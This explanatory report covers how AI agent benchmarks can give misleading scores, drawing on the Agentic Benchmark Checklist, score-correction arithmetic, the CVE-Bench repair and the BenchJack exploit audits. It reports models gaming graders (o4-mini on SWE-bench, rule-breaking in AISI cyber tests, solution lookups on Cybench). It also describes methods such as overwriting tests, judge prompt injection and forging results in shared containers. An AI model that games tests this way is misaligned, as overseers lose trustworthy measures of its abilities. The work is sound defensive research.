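# Validity checks for AI benchmarks in high-stakes domains

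## What makes a benchmark score valid?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A system's score is usually the share of tasks it passes. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions. Others test agents, which are AI models that act in several steps with tools such as a browser, a command line or a records system. An agent's task may be to repair a program or change a customer's booking.

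Benchmark scores have long influenced funding and policy. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark from the US defense research agency DARPA on which leading AI methods could not beat plain statistical ones, contributing to a long decline in funding. Governments now run such tests themselves. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes evaluations as a way to track what models can do and inform decisions about real-world use. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has used test scores to estimate how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the leading closed ones. It found DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI's internal evaluations in 2025 had put the lag at six to ten months. A government that plans its defenses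 around this gap needs accurate scores.

### The parts of a benchmark

In a test of an agent that books flights, the task is an instruction with a criterion of success, such as booking a customer the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Tuesday. The environment is everything the agent can read or change, here a simulated airline database with its fare rules and a booking tool. The reference answer is the end state the benchmark treats as correct, here a reservation on one particular flight. The grader turns the agent's result into a pass or a fail, here by comparing the final database with the reference answer. In other benchmarks, the grader is a suite of software tests, a list of criteria, a second AI model or a person. The score is the share of such tasks the agent passes.

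Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight-booking example to distinguish what an agent reports from what it achieves. The agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that checks only the closing message will pass an agent that claims to have booked the flight but didn't.

### From capability to score

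*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for inferring a capability from a score and turns them into a checklist for benchmark builders. Task validity means that a system can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the system did the task. Task validity fails if a system can solve the task without the capability, or has the capability but can't solve the task. Outcome validity fails if the grader passes an unsuccessful attempt or rejects a successful one.

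Suppose a task asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Tuesday, but the airline database holds only one. An agent that cannot compare fares will still choose the right flight, so the task is not a valid test of that ability and the score comes out too high. Poor task design can also lower scores. Anthropic cites a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it. The tests checked only one location, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail.

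Failures of outcome validity are faults in the grader. KernelBench has models write small programs for graphics processors and tests them on randomly generated inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that these inputs varied in their values but never in their shape or memory layout, so programs that would break under other layouts passed, and the benchmark overstated the rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, the graders looked for particular elements on live websites. The websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section and made one leading open-source agent's score there 28 points too low.

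A flawed reference answer also produces false fails, in which the grader rejects a completed task. τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, recorded a failure on a flight-booking problem after Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. According to Anthropic, the model's solution was better for the customer than the designers had foreseen.

Several flaws can distort the same score. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. The model scored 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. The 53-point rise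 therefore can't be attributed to the benchmark's flaws alone.

Whether a flaw counts against task validity or outcome validity depends on how the task is stated. In the airline section of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules make unchangeable. The grader passes any agent that leaves the database as it was, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%. If the task is to leave the booking alone, the idle agent succeeds without having the capability being tested, which is a failure of task validity. But if the task is to recognize that the rules forbid the change, the idle agent fails and the grader wrongly passes it, which is a failure of outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues use the case to illustrate task validity and also list it as a breach of their outcome checks. Measuring a grader's errors therefore requires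 first deciding what counts as doing the task.

### Correcting a score for grader errors

When the trouble lies in the grader and its error rates are known, simple arithmetic recovers the true success rate. Let p be the share of tasks that the system really completes. Let a be the false-pass rate, the share of failed tasks that the grader accepts, and b the false-fail rate, the share of completed tasks that it rejects. The observed score s is then the completed tasks that the grader accepts plus the failed tasks that it accepts:

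s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Solving for p gives

p = (s − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a grader accepts 25% of failed tasks (a = 0.25) and rejects 5% of completed ones (b = 0.05), a score of 0.53 implies a true completion rate of p = 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40. Out of 100 tasks, the system completes 40 and fails 60. The grader accepts 38 of the completed tasks and 15 of the failed ones, for a total of 53.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that serve as graders, and shows that the raw score is too high when p is below a / (a + b) and too low when p is above it. With the error rates in the example, this threshold is 0.83, so the grader overstates the success rate of every system whose true rate is below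 83%. Each extra point of true success adds only 0.70 points to the score, so a real gap of ten points between two systems shows up as seven.

The formula needs a and b, which benchmarks seldom provide. To estimate them, people must mark a sample of results that the grader has also marked. Small errors in the estimates can noticeably change p. In the example, p would be 0.44 if the true false-pass rate were 0.20, and 0.35 if it were 0.30. For a grader with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 and an observed score of 0.3, Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 human-labeled examples, even with unlimited test data. With very few labels, the formula can produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a film catalog with only three labeled examples of one kind, and three of the four corrected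 rates fell below zero.

A harder problem arises when the error rates differ between the systems under comparison. Suppose system A exploits a weakness in the grader and system B does not:

| | True success rate p | False-pass rate a | False-fail rate b | Observed score s | Corrected with a = 0.25 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

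System B is actually ten points better than system A but scores three points lower. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens this false gap to four points. A shared correction applies the same increasing linear function to every score, so it can widen the gap between two systems but can't change their order.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, demonstrates the problem on real data by comparing two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions, with other models as judges. He measured judge quality by the denominator of the formula, 1 − a − b, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. In the worse of the two subjects he examined, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models ranked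 the wrong one higher with high confidence.

Exploiting graders, whether deliberately or by accident, produces the same kind of difference. Late in 2025 CAISI searched its logs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, for solutions that passed the tests without fixing the bug. It found them for OpenAI's o4-mini on 5 of 498 tasks and for none of the four other models in that comparison. Five tasks change a score by one point, and CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. AISI's later cybersecurity tests found more frequent rule-breaking. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs with rule-breaking ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Breaking the rules may not earn a pass, so these figures are not false-pass rates, but they show that systems differ in how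 often they try to get around the task.

The false-pass rate can also change for a single system. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a model trained against a flawed automatic grader. During training, the grader's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The grader therefore accepted at least 56% of the wrong answers at the start and over 99% at the end. An error rate measured before training would no longer have applied afterwards.

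False-fail rates can differ between systems too. Anthropic reports that METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated threshold but the grader required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions lost credit relative to models that ignored them. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says that loopholes similarly penalize the models that keep most closely to the intent of the task.

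The obvious remedy is to estimate a and b separately for each system, but this multiplies the labeling required. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did so for the two arms of an interactive evaluation, with 48 labeled examples in each. The difference between the arms shrank from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Because the interval includes zero, we can't tell which arm did better. Many researchers will want to reuse error rates measured on other data instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured its judge model's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human comments, which the sample did not contain. It calls the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested, which seems fair.

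Even a perfect correction fixes only outcome validity. It recovers the share of tasks that the system completed, but that share is still misleading if a system can complete them without the capability the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Contamination, noise and construct validity

A score can also be misleading when the tasks and the grader work as designed. For example, a model trained on leaked test questions can pass by memorizing the answers, without having the skill. New questions of the same design would expose this. CAISI distinguishes this problem from solution contamination, in which the agent finds the answer during the test. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 and o3 retrieved solutions from online write-ups. Solution contamination is a flaw of task validity because the environment contains a shortcut, and it can occur even with questions written after the model's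 release. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes another case, in which the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench because a misconfigured environment included each project's later history, with the fixes in it.

Statistical noise comes from the limited number of tasks and from agents behaving differently from run to run. A score of 0.53 on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about ten points either way. On 10,000 tasks the margin shrinks to about one point, but if the grader has the error rates of the earlier example, the score is still 13 points too high, because adding tasks doesn't correct the grader's bias. Many benchmark papers don't report the noise. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical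 tests to compare results. Scores also vary with the test setup. According to The Decoder, the research organization Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved one model's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points.

Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it is meant to represent. A medical exam may have sound questions and flawless marking, yet a high score may still be weak evidence of clinical reasoning with a patient in the room. Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which rankings agreed, to look for this weakness. The rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, resembled those on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. These correlations cannot prove that a benchmark is invalid,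 since "bias" may cover several things. They are still a problem for buyers, because BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

### What makes a domain high-stakes

The correction formula suits most software testing better than it suits medicine, law, finance or security, because it assumes that each attempt at a task objectively succeeds or fails. Lee and colleagues say they treat human disagreement as absent or already resolved. Anthropic likewise advises benchmark builders to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. That is sensible advice for a coding test, but two competent physicians may disagree about a diagnosis, and a benchmark that drops every such case leaves out much of a physician's work.

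Some failures are also more serious than others, but the success rate p counts ordering a needless blood test the same as missing a heart attack.

Finally, the true result may arrive late or never. A failing test reveals a software bug within seconds, but a badly drafted contract clause may do no harm until a dispute years later, and an intrusion that a security system misses may stay hidden. To estimate a and b, someone must know which tasks the system really completed. In these fields, people often have to rely on an expert's opinion at the time, which can be wrong.

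## What does a manual checklist catch?

The simplest way to look for flaws in a benchmark is to check its paper and code against a list of known faults. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC) is such a list for benchmarks that test agents. Zhu and colleagues released it in 2025 with an assessment of ten benchmarks. The checklist breaks task validity and outcome validity into yes-or-no items that builders or users can check one at a time.

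BetterBench (2024) set out general best practices for AI benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues drew on it, but noted that such guides mostly dealt with multiple-choice questions and with text generation that needs no multistep reasoning. An agent benchmark has more parts that can break because it needs a simulated environment and working tools, and its result may be a program or an altered database rather than a multiple-choice answer.

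### How the checklist came about

The team started with the benchmarks that eight AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, used to present new models between January 2024 and March 2025. They added benchmarks that had won awards at academic conferences, for a total of 78. They then selected 17 that test agents and read these alongside existing evaluation frameworks and earlier reports of faults. One report described rate limits on WebArena's simulated websites that stopped agents from finishing their tasks. The team also used research on software testing and their own experience building benchmarks.

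Many checklist items come from specific past failures. KernelBench, for example, left the reference program's results in GPU memory, where an agent's program could read them. The checklist therefore includes checking whether the benchmark clears all leftover data between runs.

The online version, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, has 43 items: 20 on outcome validity, 10 on task validity and 13 on reporting. An assessor scores each applicable item 1 if the benchmark satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't, then averages the scores within each part. The overall score is the unweighted average of the three part scores.

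### Items for each kind of grader

The outcome items that apply depend on how the benchmark grades answers. If the grader compares the agent's whole answer with a reference text, it has to accept equivalent wordings and harmless extra words, or it will reject correct answers. A grader that only searches the answer for the reference text tends to accept wrong answers. If the reference is "63 minutes", it will accept "not 63 minutes" or a list of every possible duration. Reviewers check whether the grader handles negation, whether it resists such lists, and whether the reference is too complex to guess. If the grader extracts a final answer from a longer text, the instructions must state the expected format. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by Kydlíček and Gandenberger that unstated assumptions about format lowered scores by 5.3%.

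Unit tests are short programs that run one piece of code and check its output. They can pass faulty code when they miss a case. For instance, a SWE-bench test for a plotting library removed both coordinates of the same data points, so it accepted a patch that breaks when only one coordinate is missing. Under the checklist, builders should have people verify the tests and should measure test quality objectively, for example by the share of the code the tests run. End-to-end tests, which simulate a user's whole session, must also give the same result each time. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, lost a point here because fixed time limits in its tests could fail a correct program on a slow machine.

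In a fuzz test, the grader runs the agent's program and a reference program on many generated inputs and compares the outputs. The inputs need to include edge cases and cover the relevant sizes, data types and memory layouts. They also need to affect the output. One KernelBench task uses the function relu(x − 2), which returns x − 2 if that is positive and zero otherwise. The correct output is zero for any input below 2, so a program that always returns zero passes on those inputs. Another task takes the average of a softmax, which converts n numbers into shares that add up to 1. That average is 1/n whatever the numbers are, so a program can return 1/n without computing the softmax.

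Other graders compare the end state of the environment with a reference state. The reference should cover every state that counts as success, or the grader will reject valid solutions that the builders did not foresee. Success should also require a change that a trivial action can't produce. The third item is that the grader should also check parts of the environment that the task should leave alone. OSWorld and WebArena both failed this item. Their graders check only the state relevant to the task, so an agent can complete the task, do something harmful elsewhere and still pass. In a patient record or a bank ledger, that side effect could matter more than the task.

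Under the checklist, a benchmark that uses a judge model should include evidence that the judge is accurate, is self-consistent, agrees with people and can't be manipulated by an agent. One WebArena question is how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the judge model accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53.

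### Items for tasks and reporting

The checklist's task items cover the tools, the environment and how the tasks were built. The instructions should give the tool versions, and outside services should stay available during the test. The environment should be frozen at release, and the agent should have no access to the reference answers. Someone should have verified each reference answer and shown that each task is solvable.

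The checklist also calls for an oracle solver, a program that completes every task automatically. If a known correct solution fails, either the task or the grader is broken. This guards against false fails but not false passes. For those, the checklist recommends pilot runs and a close look at odd results. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

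The 13 reporting items matter most for flaws that the builders can't remove. To show what good reporting looks like, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the documentation of BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. A check of 500 tasks had found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. Writing e for this error rate and p₀ for a system's published score, they estimate its true success rate as

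e + (1 − 2e)p₀

This lowers the leading system's score from 74.9% to about 69%, with a 95% interval from 66.8% to 71.4%. Given this uncertainty, its true rank could be from first to thirteenth.

Publishing such an interval is an improvement, but the formula is doubtful. It assumes that 11.65% of the grader's passes and 11.65% of its failures are wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead applies the error rates to the tasks the system actually completed or failed. With both rates at 11.65%, it would raise the leader's score to about 82%. Neither assumption fits BIRD well. When a reference query is wrong, the grader will usually reject correct answers, but it will also reject most incorrect ones, so the published scores are probably too low. At the bottom of the ranking, the first formula raises a model's score from 6.3% to between 14.6% and 18.4%, which probably counts many failures as successes.

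### Scores for ten benchmarks

The team chose ten benchmarks with public code from the 17. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues), lists the percentage scores below. The third column gives the number of outcome items the assessors applied to each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Outcome validity | Outcome items applied | Task validity | Reporting | Overall |
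|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 100 | 1 | 90 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 100 | 2 | 100 | 69.2 | 89.7 |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 100 | 2 | 60 | 53.8 | 71.3 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 50 | 8 | 100 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 66.7 | 3 | 80 | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | 50 | 4 | 80 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
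| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 50 | 2 | 100 | 30.8 | 60.3 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 50 | 4 | 60 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| WebArena (website use) | 50 | 10 | 40 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| KernelBench (graphics-processor programs) | 0 | 3 | 80 | 53.8 | 44.6 |

Seven of the ten benchmarks fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. A benchmark falls short if it misses a single item, so these counts include both minor and serious faults. MLE-bench fell short on task validity because its instructions omit the versions of tools such as Python, and SWE-Lancer did because an agent could rewrite the tests that grade it. Yet SWE-Lancer scores 80 on task validity, while GAIA, where the assessors found no exploitable flaw, scores 60. GAIA lost points because it doesn't state tool versions or rate limits, has no standard way to handle errors, and has no oracle solver.

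The benchmarks differ less in their reporting. Only MLE-bench gave any measure of statistical significance, and only GAIA reported the score of a trivial system, a search engine. A trivial agent takes almost no compute to run, and running one on τ-bench before release would have revealed a serious fault.

### How far the scores were off

Assessors can use a checklist item to decide where to look for a fault, but not to measure how much the fault changes the results. The team ran experiments on several of the benchmarks to measure this effect.

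The do-nothing agent, or null agent, passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. In the conference talk slides, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu compares the null agent with a newer model, o3-mini-high, which also scored 35%. A second trivial agent, which prints the entire database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It gained the extra points on tasks where the grader searches the reply for short text such as "4".

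The null agent compares even better with real agents when τ-bench measures reliability, because a task then counts only if the agent passes it on every one of several attempts. A real agent's score falls or stays level as the number of attempts grows, while the null agent's stays at 38%.

SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but anyone could list and overwrite the archive's contents without the password. An agent that replaced the tests with one that always passes would score 100% without completing any jobs. This shows that an agent could cheat, but not that any published score came from cheating. The τ-bench fault benefits any agent that gives up on an impossible request, even if the agent isn't cheating.

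To get the 31-point estimate for KernelBench, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in three generated programs for each task in the benchmark's first level and write tests to expose them. They checked these tests by hand, then ran them on Sakana AI's full collection of programs. Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, says instead that 31% of the programs graded correct were wrong. The two statements agree only if the grader accepted almost every program. If it accepted 80%, for example, Kang's figure would mean an overestimate of 25 points. Both figures cover only Sakana AI's programs, and the error could be larger or smaller for another company's.

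WebArena's faults inflated scores by a smaller amount, 1.4% to 5.2%. Its text search ignores irrelevant material in an answer, so an agent can pass by including everything it finds. The judge model also accepts an empty reply when the correct reply is that no answer exists.

OSWorld's error went in the other direction. Its scores were too low because changes to live websites had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks. The reported underestimate of 28 percentage points matches the share of tasks that broke. The score would be that much too low only if the agent should have passed all 13, so 28 points is best read as an upper limit.

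### The repair of CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites. It runs isolated copies of real web applications with known security holes, and the grader checks whether the agent has reached one of several set goals, such as taking the site offline. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe in *CVE-Bench v2.0* how they used the checklist to repair the benchmark.

The larger fault concerned attacks in which the intruder can't read a database directly but can infer its contents from delays. The intruder sends a request that makes the database pause if a guess is right, then times the reply. The original grader recorded a success if the pause command appeared in the database's log. But the log includes parts of requests that the database never executed, so an agent could put the command there, learn nothing and still pass. The new version requires the agent to extract data from a particular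 column of the database. This repair changed nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%.

In another type of attack, the agent has to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader recorded a success whenever the server received a request, without checking who had sent it. Because the agents shared a network with the server, they could contact it directly. The team noticed this in pilot runs, when an agent based on GPT-4o, which they considered a relatively weak reasoner, kept succeeding at a fairly complex task. The server now accepts traffic only from the web application. This fix changed three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%.

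The team also made smaller repairs. The grader had counted a failed login as a success in two tasks, and in a third the agent could open the administrator's page without credentials. The benchmark now generates its secret values at the start of each run, so that a model can't have memorized them in training.

The NeurIPS version of *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same single figure for this work as the preprint, a 33% reduction in CVE-Bench's overestimation from applying the checklist. This appears to be the 32.5% from the first repair, rounded up, which is the largest fall from one repair and not the combined effect of both.

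The preprint describes the 33% as an absolute reduction, meaning percentage points, but both repairs' figures more likely describe success on the affected tasks than on the whole benchmark. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, according to Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*. The nine tasks affected by the first repair are 22.5% of the total and the three affected by the second are 7.5%, so the repairs could not have lowered an overall score by 32.5 and 10 points. If the figures cover only the affected tasks, the first repair lowered an agent's overall score by at most about seven points and the second by less than one. Seven points is still a lot, since the original paper, *CVE-Bench*, reported that leading AI systems succeeded only 13% of the time.

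CVE-Bench v2.0 is a documented repair, but the case was unusually favorable because members of the same team built both the benchmark and the checklist. The scores for the other ten benchmarks apply to the versions that Zhu and colleagues examined, and they warn that their conclusions may not hold for later releases.

### Weaknesses of the checklist

Two careful assessors could easily give the same benchmark different scores. Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench's null agent, which does nothing, as their example of failed task validity, yet τ-bench received full marks for task validity, including the item on exploitable flaws. WebArena lost the point for that item because a do-nothing agent could pass some of its tasks. In the preprint's main text, Zhu and colleagues also criticize WebArena for using a judge model without validating it, but in the detailed assessment WebArena gets the point because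 its builders had measured the judge's accuracy. The two faults in CVE-Bench are listed under different items in the preprint and in the later account of the repair. Zhu and colleagues report no test of agreement between independent raters, and no one else appears to have published one.

Another problem is that the scoring counts all items within a part equally, whether they concern a missing version number or a flaw that lets an agent score 100%. An item's weight in the overall score also depends on how many other items in its part apply. MLE-bench gets full marks for outcome validity from a single item, which decides a third of its overall score, while one reporting item moves that score by only 2.6 points. The individual findings are therefore more useful than the totals, and a buyer shouldn't choose one benchmark over another because it scores 65 rather than 60.

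Good assessments also require a lot of expert work. An assessor who relies on a benchmark's own paper can confirm that its builders checked the reference answers, but not that they checked them well. Several of the points in the ten assessments are based on statements in the benchmarks' papers. To go further, the team had to write exploits, verify tests by hand and ask cybersecurity experts to confirm the changes to CVE-Bench. Assessing a medical or legal benchmark this way would require a physician or a lawyer as well as a programmer.

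The 17 benchmarks behind the checklist include one on cybersecurity and none on medicine, law or finance. Many of the checklist's items still apply in those fields. For example, a hospital simulation can leak its answers just as a programming test can. Other items assume that a correct answer exists and that someone can verify it. If two specialists disagree about a treatment, an assessor can't tell whether the benchmark satisfies the item on verified reference answers.

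Full marks don't rule out serious faults either. Cybench satisfied every item on task and outcome validity, including the one on keeping agents away from the answers. The assessors marked that item as satisfied because agents could not directly reach the part of the system that held the reference solutions. But models in CAISI's tests found solutions on the open internet.

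## Can a benchmark be passed without doing its tasks?

A checklist catches a flaw only if the assessor notices it. Another approach is to try to earn a high score without doing any of the benchmark's tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this with BenchJack, a UC Berkeley system that directs an AI coding agent to study a benchmark's code and then exploit its grader.

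BenchJack seeks the highest score it can get by reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task. It takes this approach because a score is easier to verify than a claimed flaw. If an auditor reports that a grader handles its input unsafely, someone who knows the code has to work out whether this is true and whether it matters, but something is clearly wrong if a program that does no work scores 100%. Wang and colleagues also wanted to find flaws before agents exploit them, since searching recorded runs can only reveal an exploit after it has happened.

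### How the audit works

BenchJack starts by locating the command that starts the benchmark, the code that assigns scores and the files that hold the reference answers. It also looks for every point where the grader reads something the agent could have changed, and lists all the tasks so it can record which ones each flaw affects.

Next, it scans the code for eight classes of flaw and reports whether each is present, absent or uncertain, with evidence from the code. Simple search tools can find some flaws, such as places where the grader runs text as a program. They are less useful for faulty scoring logic, which the coding agent has to find by reading the code.

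Finally, BenchJack writes a program that runs the benchmark and tries to pass as many tasks as possible. This program usually takes the place of the AI model, sending a scripted reply when the benchmark's agent software requests the model's next action. The coding agent then checks the program against a set of rules and revises it.

The rules matter because anyone can get a perfect score by editing the results. The program must start the benchmark through its official entry point and can't change the benchmark's code beforehand. It must use the default agent, or a minimal one without extra tools. It can rely only on information and actions available to a model under test. The instructions also forbid memorized answers and downloaded files.

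Not every demonstration followed these rules. On MLE-bench, the program downloaded the public data from which the benchmark had drawn its hidden test answers. A real agent could have done the same, because MLE-bench allowed internet access. The WebArena demonstration is harder to defend because the program answered on behalf of the judge model and, for some tasks, used a stand-in website that displayed the content the grader checked for. An agent under test controls neither the judge model nor the website, so the perfect score on WebArena probably overstates what an agent could achieve.

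### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues derived the classes from past cases of reward hacking. The table gives an example of each from the audit, with the remedy.

| Flaw class | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's code and the tests in the same container, a self-contained software environment, so the agent's code can change the test results. | Grade in a separate environment and copy in only the agent's output. |
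| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena, a test of network management, published 5,000 questions and their answers in its public code repository. | Keep answers out of the agent's reach, and block internet access that the task doesn't need. |
| Remote code execution | AgentBench's grader ran part of the agent's answer as code, which let the agent alter the grader. | Treat the agent's output as data and check its format. |
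| Judge prompt injection | WebArena inserted the agent's answer directly into the judge model's prompt, so the answer could contain instructions to the judge. | Mark off the agent's text, and check the verdict against fixed rules where possible. |
| Weak string matching | Many WebArena tasks accept any answer that contains the right word or number, so one long list can pass many of them. | Require an exact or near-exact match for short answers, and test the matcher on wrong ones. |
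| Evaluation logic gaps | MLE-bench did not count it as a failure when its scoring code crashed on a submission. | Count errors as failures, and run a null agent on every task. |
| Trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE, a set of very long programming tasks, read the score from a file that the agent could write. | Compute the score from evidence that the agent can't alter. |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gave one component administrator rights and control over the host computer's containers, which its tasks don't need. | Give the agent only the access that the task requires. |

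Flaws that are harmless alone can be serious together. Internet access helps an agent cheat only if there is something useful online. On MLE-bench, agents had internet access and the hidden answers came from public data, so agents could find the answers to almost the whole test.

Wang and colleagues turned the remedies into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Six groups cover the flaws above, and the seventh covers whether builders attacked their own benchmark before release. The list is narrower than the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It mostly concerns false passes and has no questions about whether the reference answers are correct or the builders report statistical uncertainty.

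### Results on ten benchmarks

BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks in the study. Without solving any tasks, the exploits passed every task in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena. They passed about 99% of the tasks in MLE-bench and NetArena, and 90% in SkillsBench, a test of coding skills. The SkillsBench exploit missed nine tasks because of problems loading their software, not because the grader detected the exploit. The lowest score was on AgentBench, where the exploit passed 300 of 903 tasks, all in the database section.

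Two of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, had done well on task validity under the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. MLE-bench had also met the checklist's requirement to keep answers out of the agent's reach. The two teams may have examined different versions, but the results suggest that trying to break a benchmark can reveal faults that a careful reading misses.

BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws, but this total is a poor measure of how far a score could be wrong. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a flaw in one of them can change the score by at most 0.2 percentage points. Fifty such flaws could change it by up to ten points, while the shared container allowed a single exploit to pass all 500 tasks. Isolation failures were less common than some other flaws but tended to affect every task. Builders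 with limited time should therefore start with the parts of the evaluation that all tasks share.

The total of 219 flaws is also less certain than the scores, because the coding agent reported the flaws and Wang and colleagues describe no human check of them. The working exploits confirm only the flaws they used.

### Why many repairs failed

Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair each benchmark, using the exploit and the list of flaws. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, it often found another exploit. The table shows the share of tasks it passed each time.

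| Benchmark | First attack | New attack after one round of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

The rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: WebArena, OSWorld, AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. Up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the rate below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Those two were already below 10% after one round, so the extra rounds made the most difference to SWE-bench Pro and AgentBench.

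Repairs tended to fail where the agent and the grader shared an environment. Terminal-Bench's repair wrapped the test results in a random code that the agent couldn't guess, to prevent forgery. But the agent had full control of the machine and could replace the program that ran the tests, so the false results came out wrapped in the right code. In SkillsBench, a cleanup step removed suspicious files below a certain size, so the new attack used larger ones. An agent that controls the grader's machine can also interfere with any check added there.

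SWE-bench Pro's repairs went further, cutting off internet access, making the grading folder read-only and moving the program that interprets test results outside the agent's container. The new attack still passed 171 of the 266 tasks from Python projects, because the tests for those tasks still ran alongside the agent's code and could produce false results. It passed none of the 465 tasks in other languages.

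According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a repair held was whether the grader read material from a process or container separate from the agent's. They identified this pattern in only ten benchmarks, after seeing the results. The FrontierSWE result is also less clear than it looks, because the original software images were unavailable and the substitutes lacked files, so several test scripts stopped before the repair took effect. Wang and colleagues say that the attack also worked where the repair did run.

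Separating the agent from the grader doesn't help if the agent can get the answers elsewhere. A fix to MLE-bench removed the private answers from the agent's container, but the agent could still recover nearly all of them from the public data.

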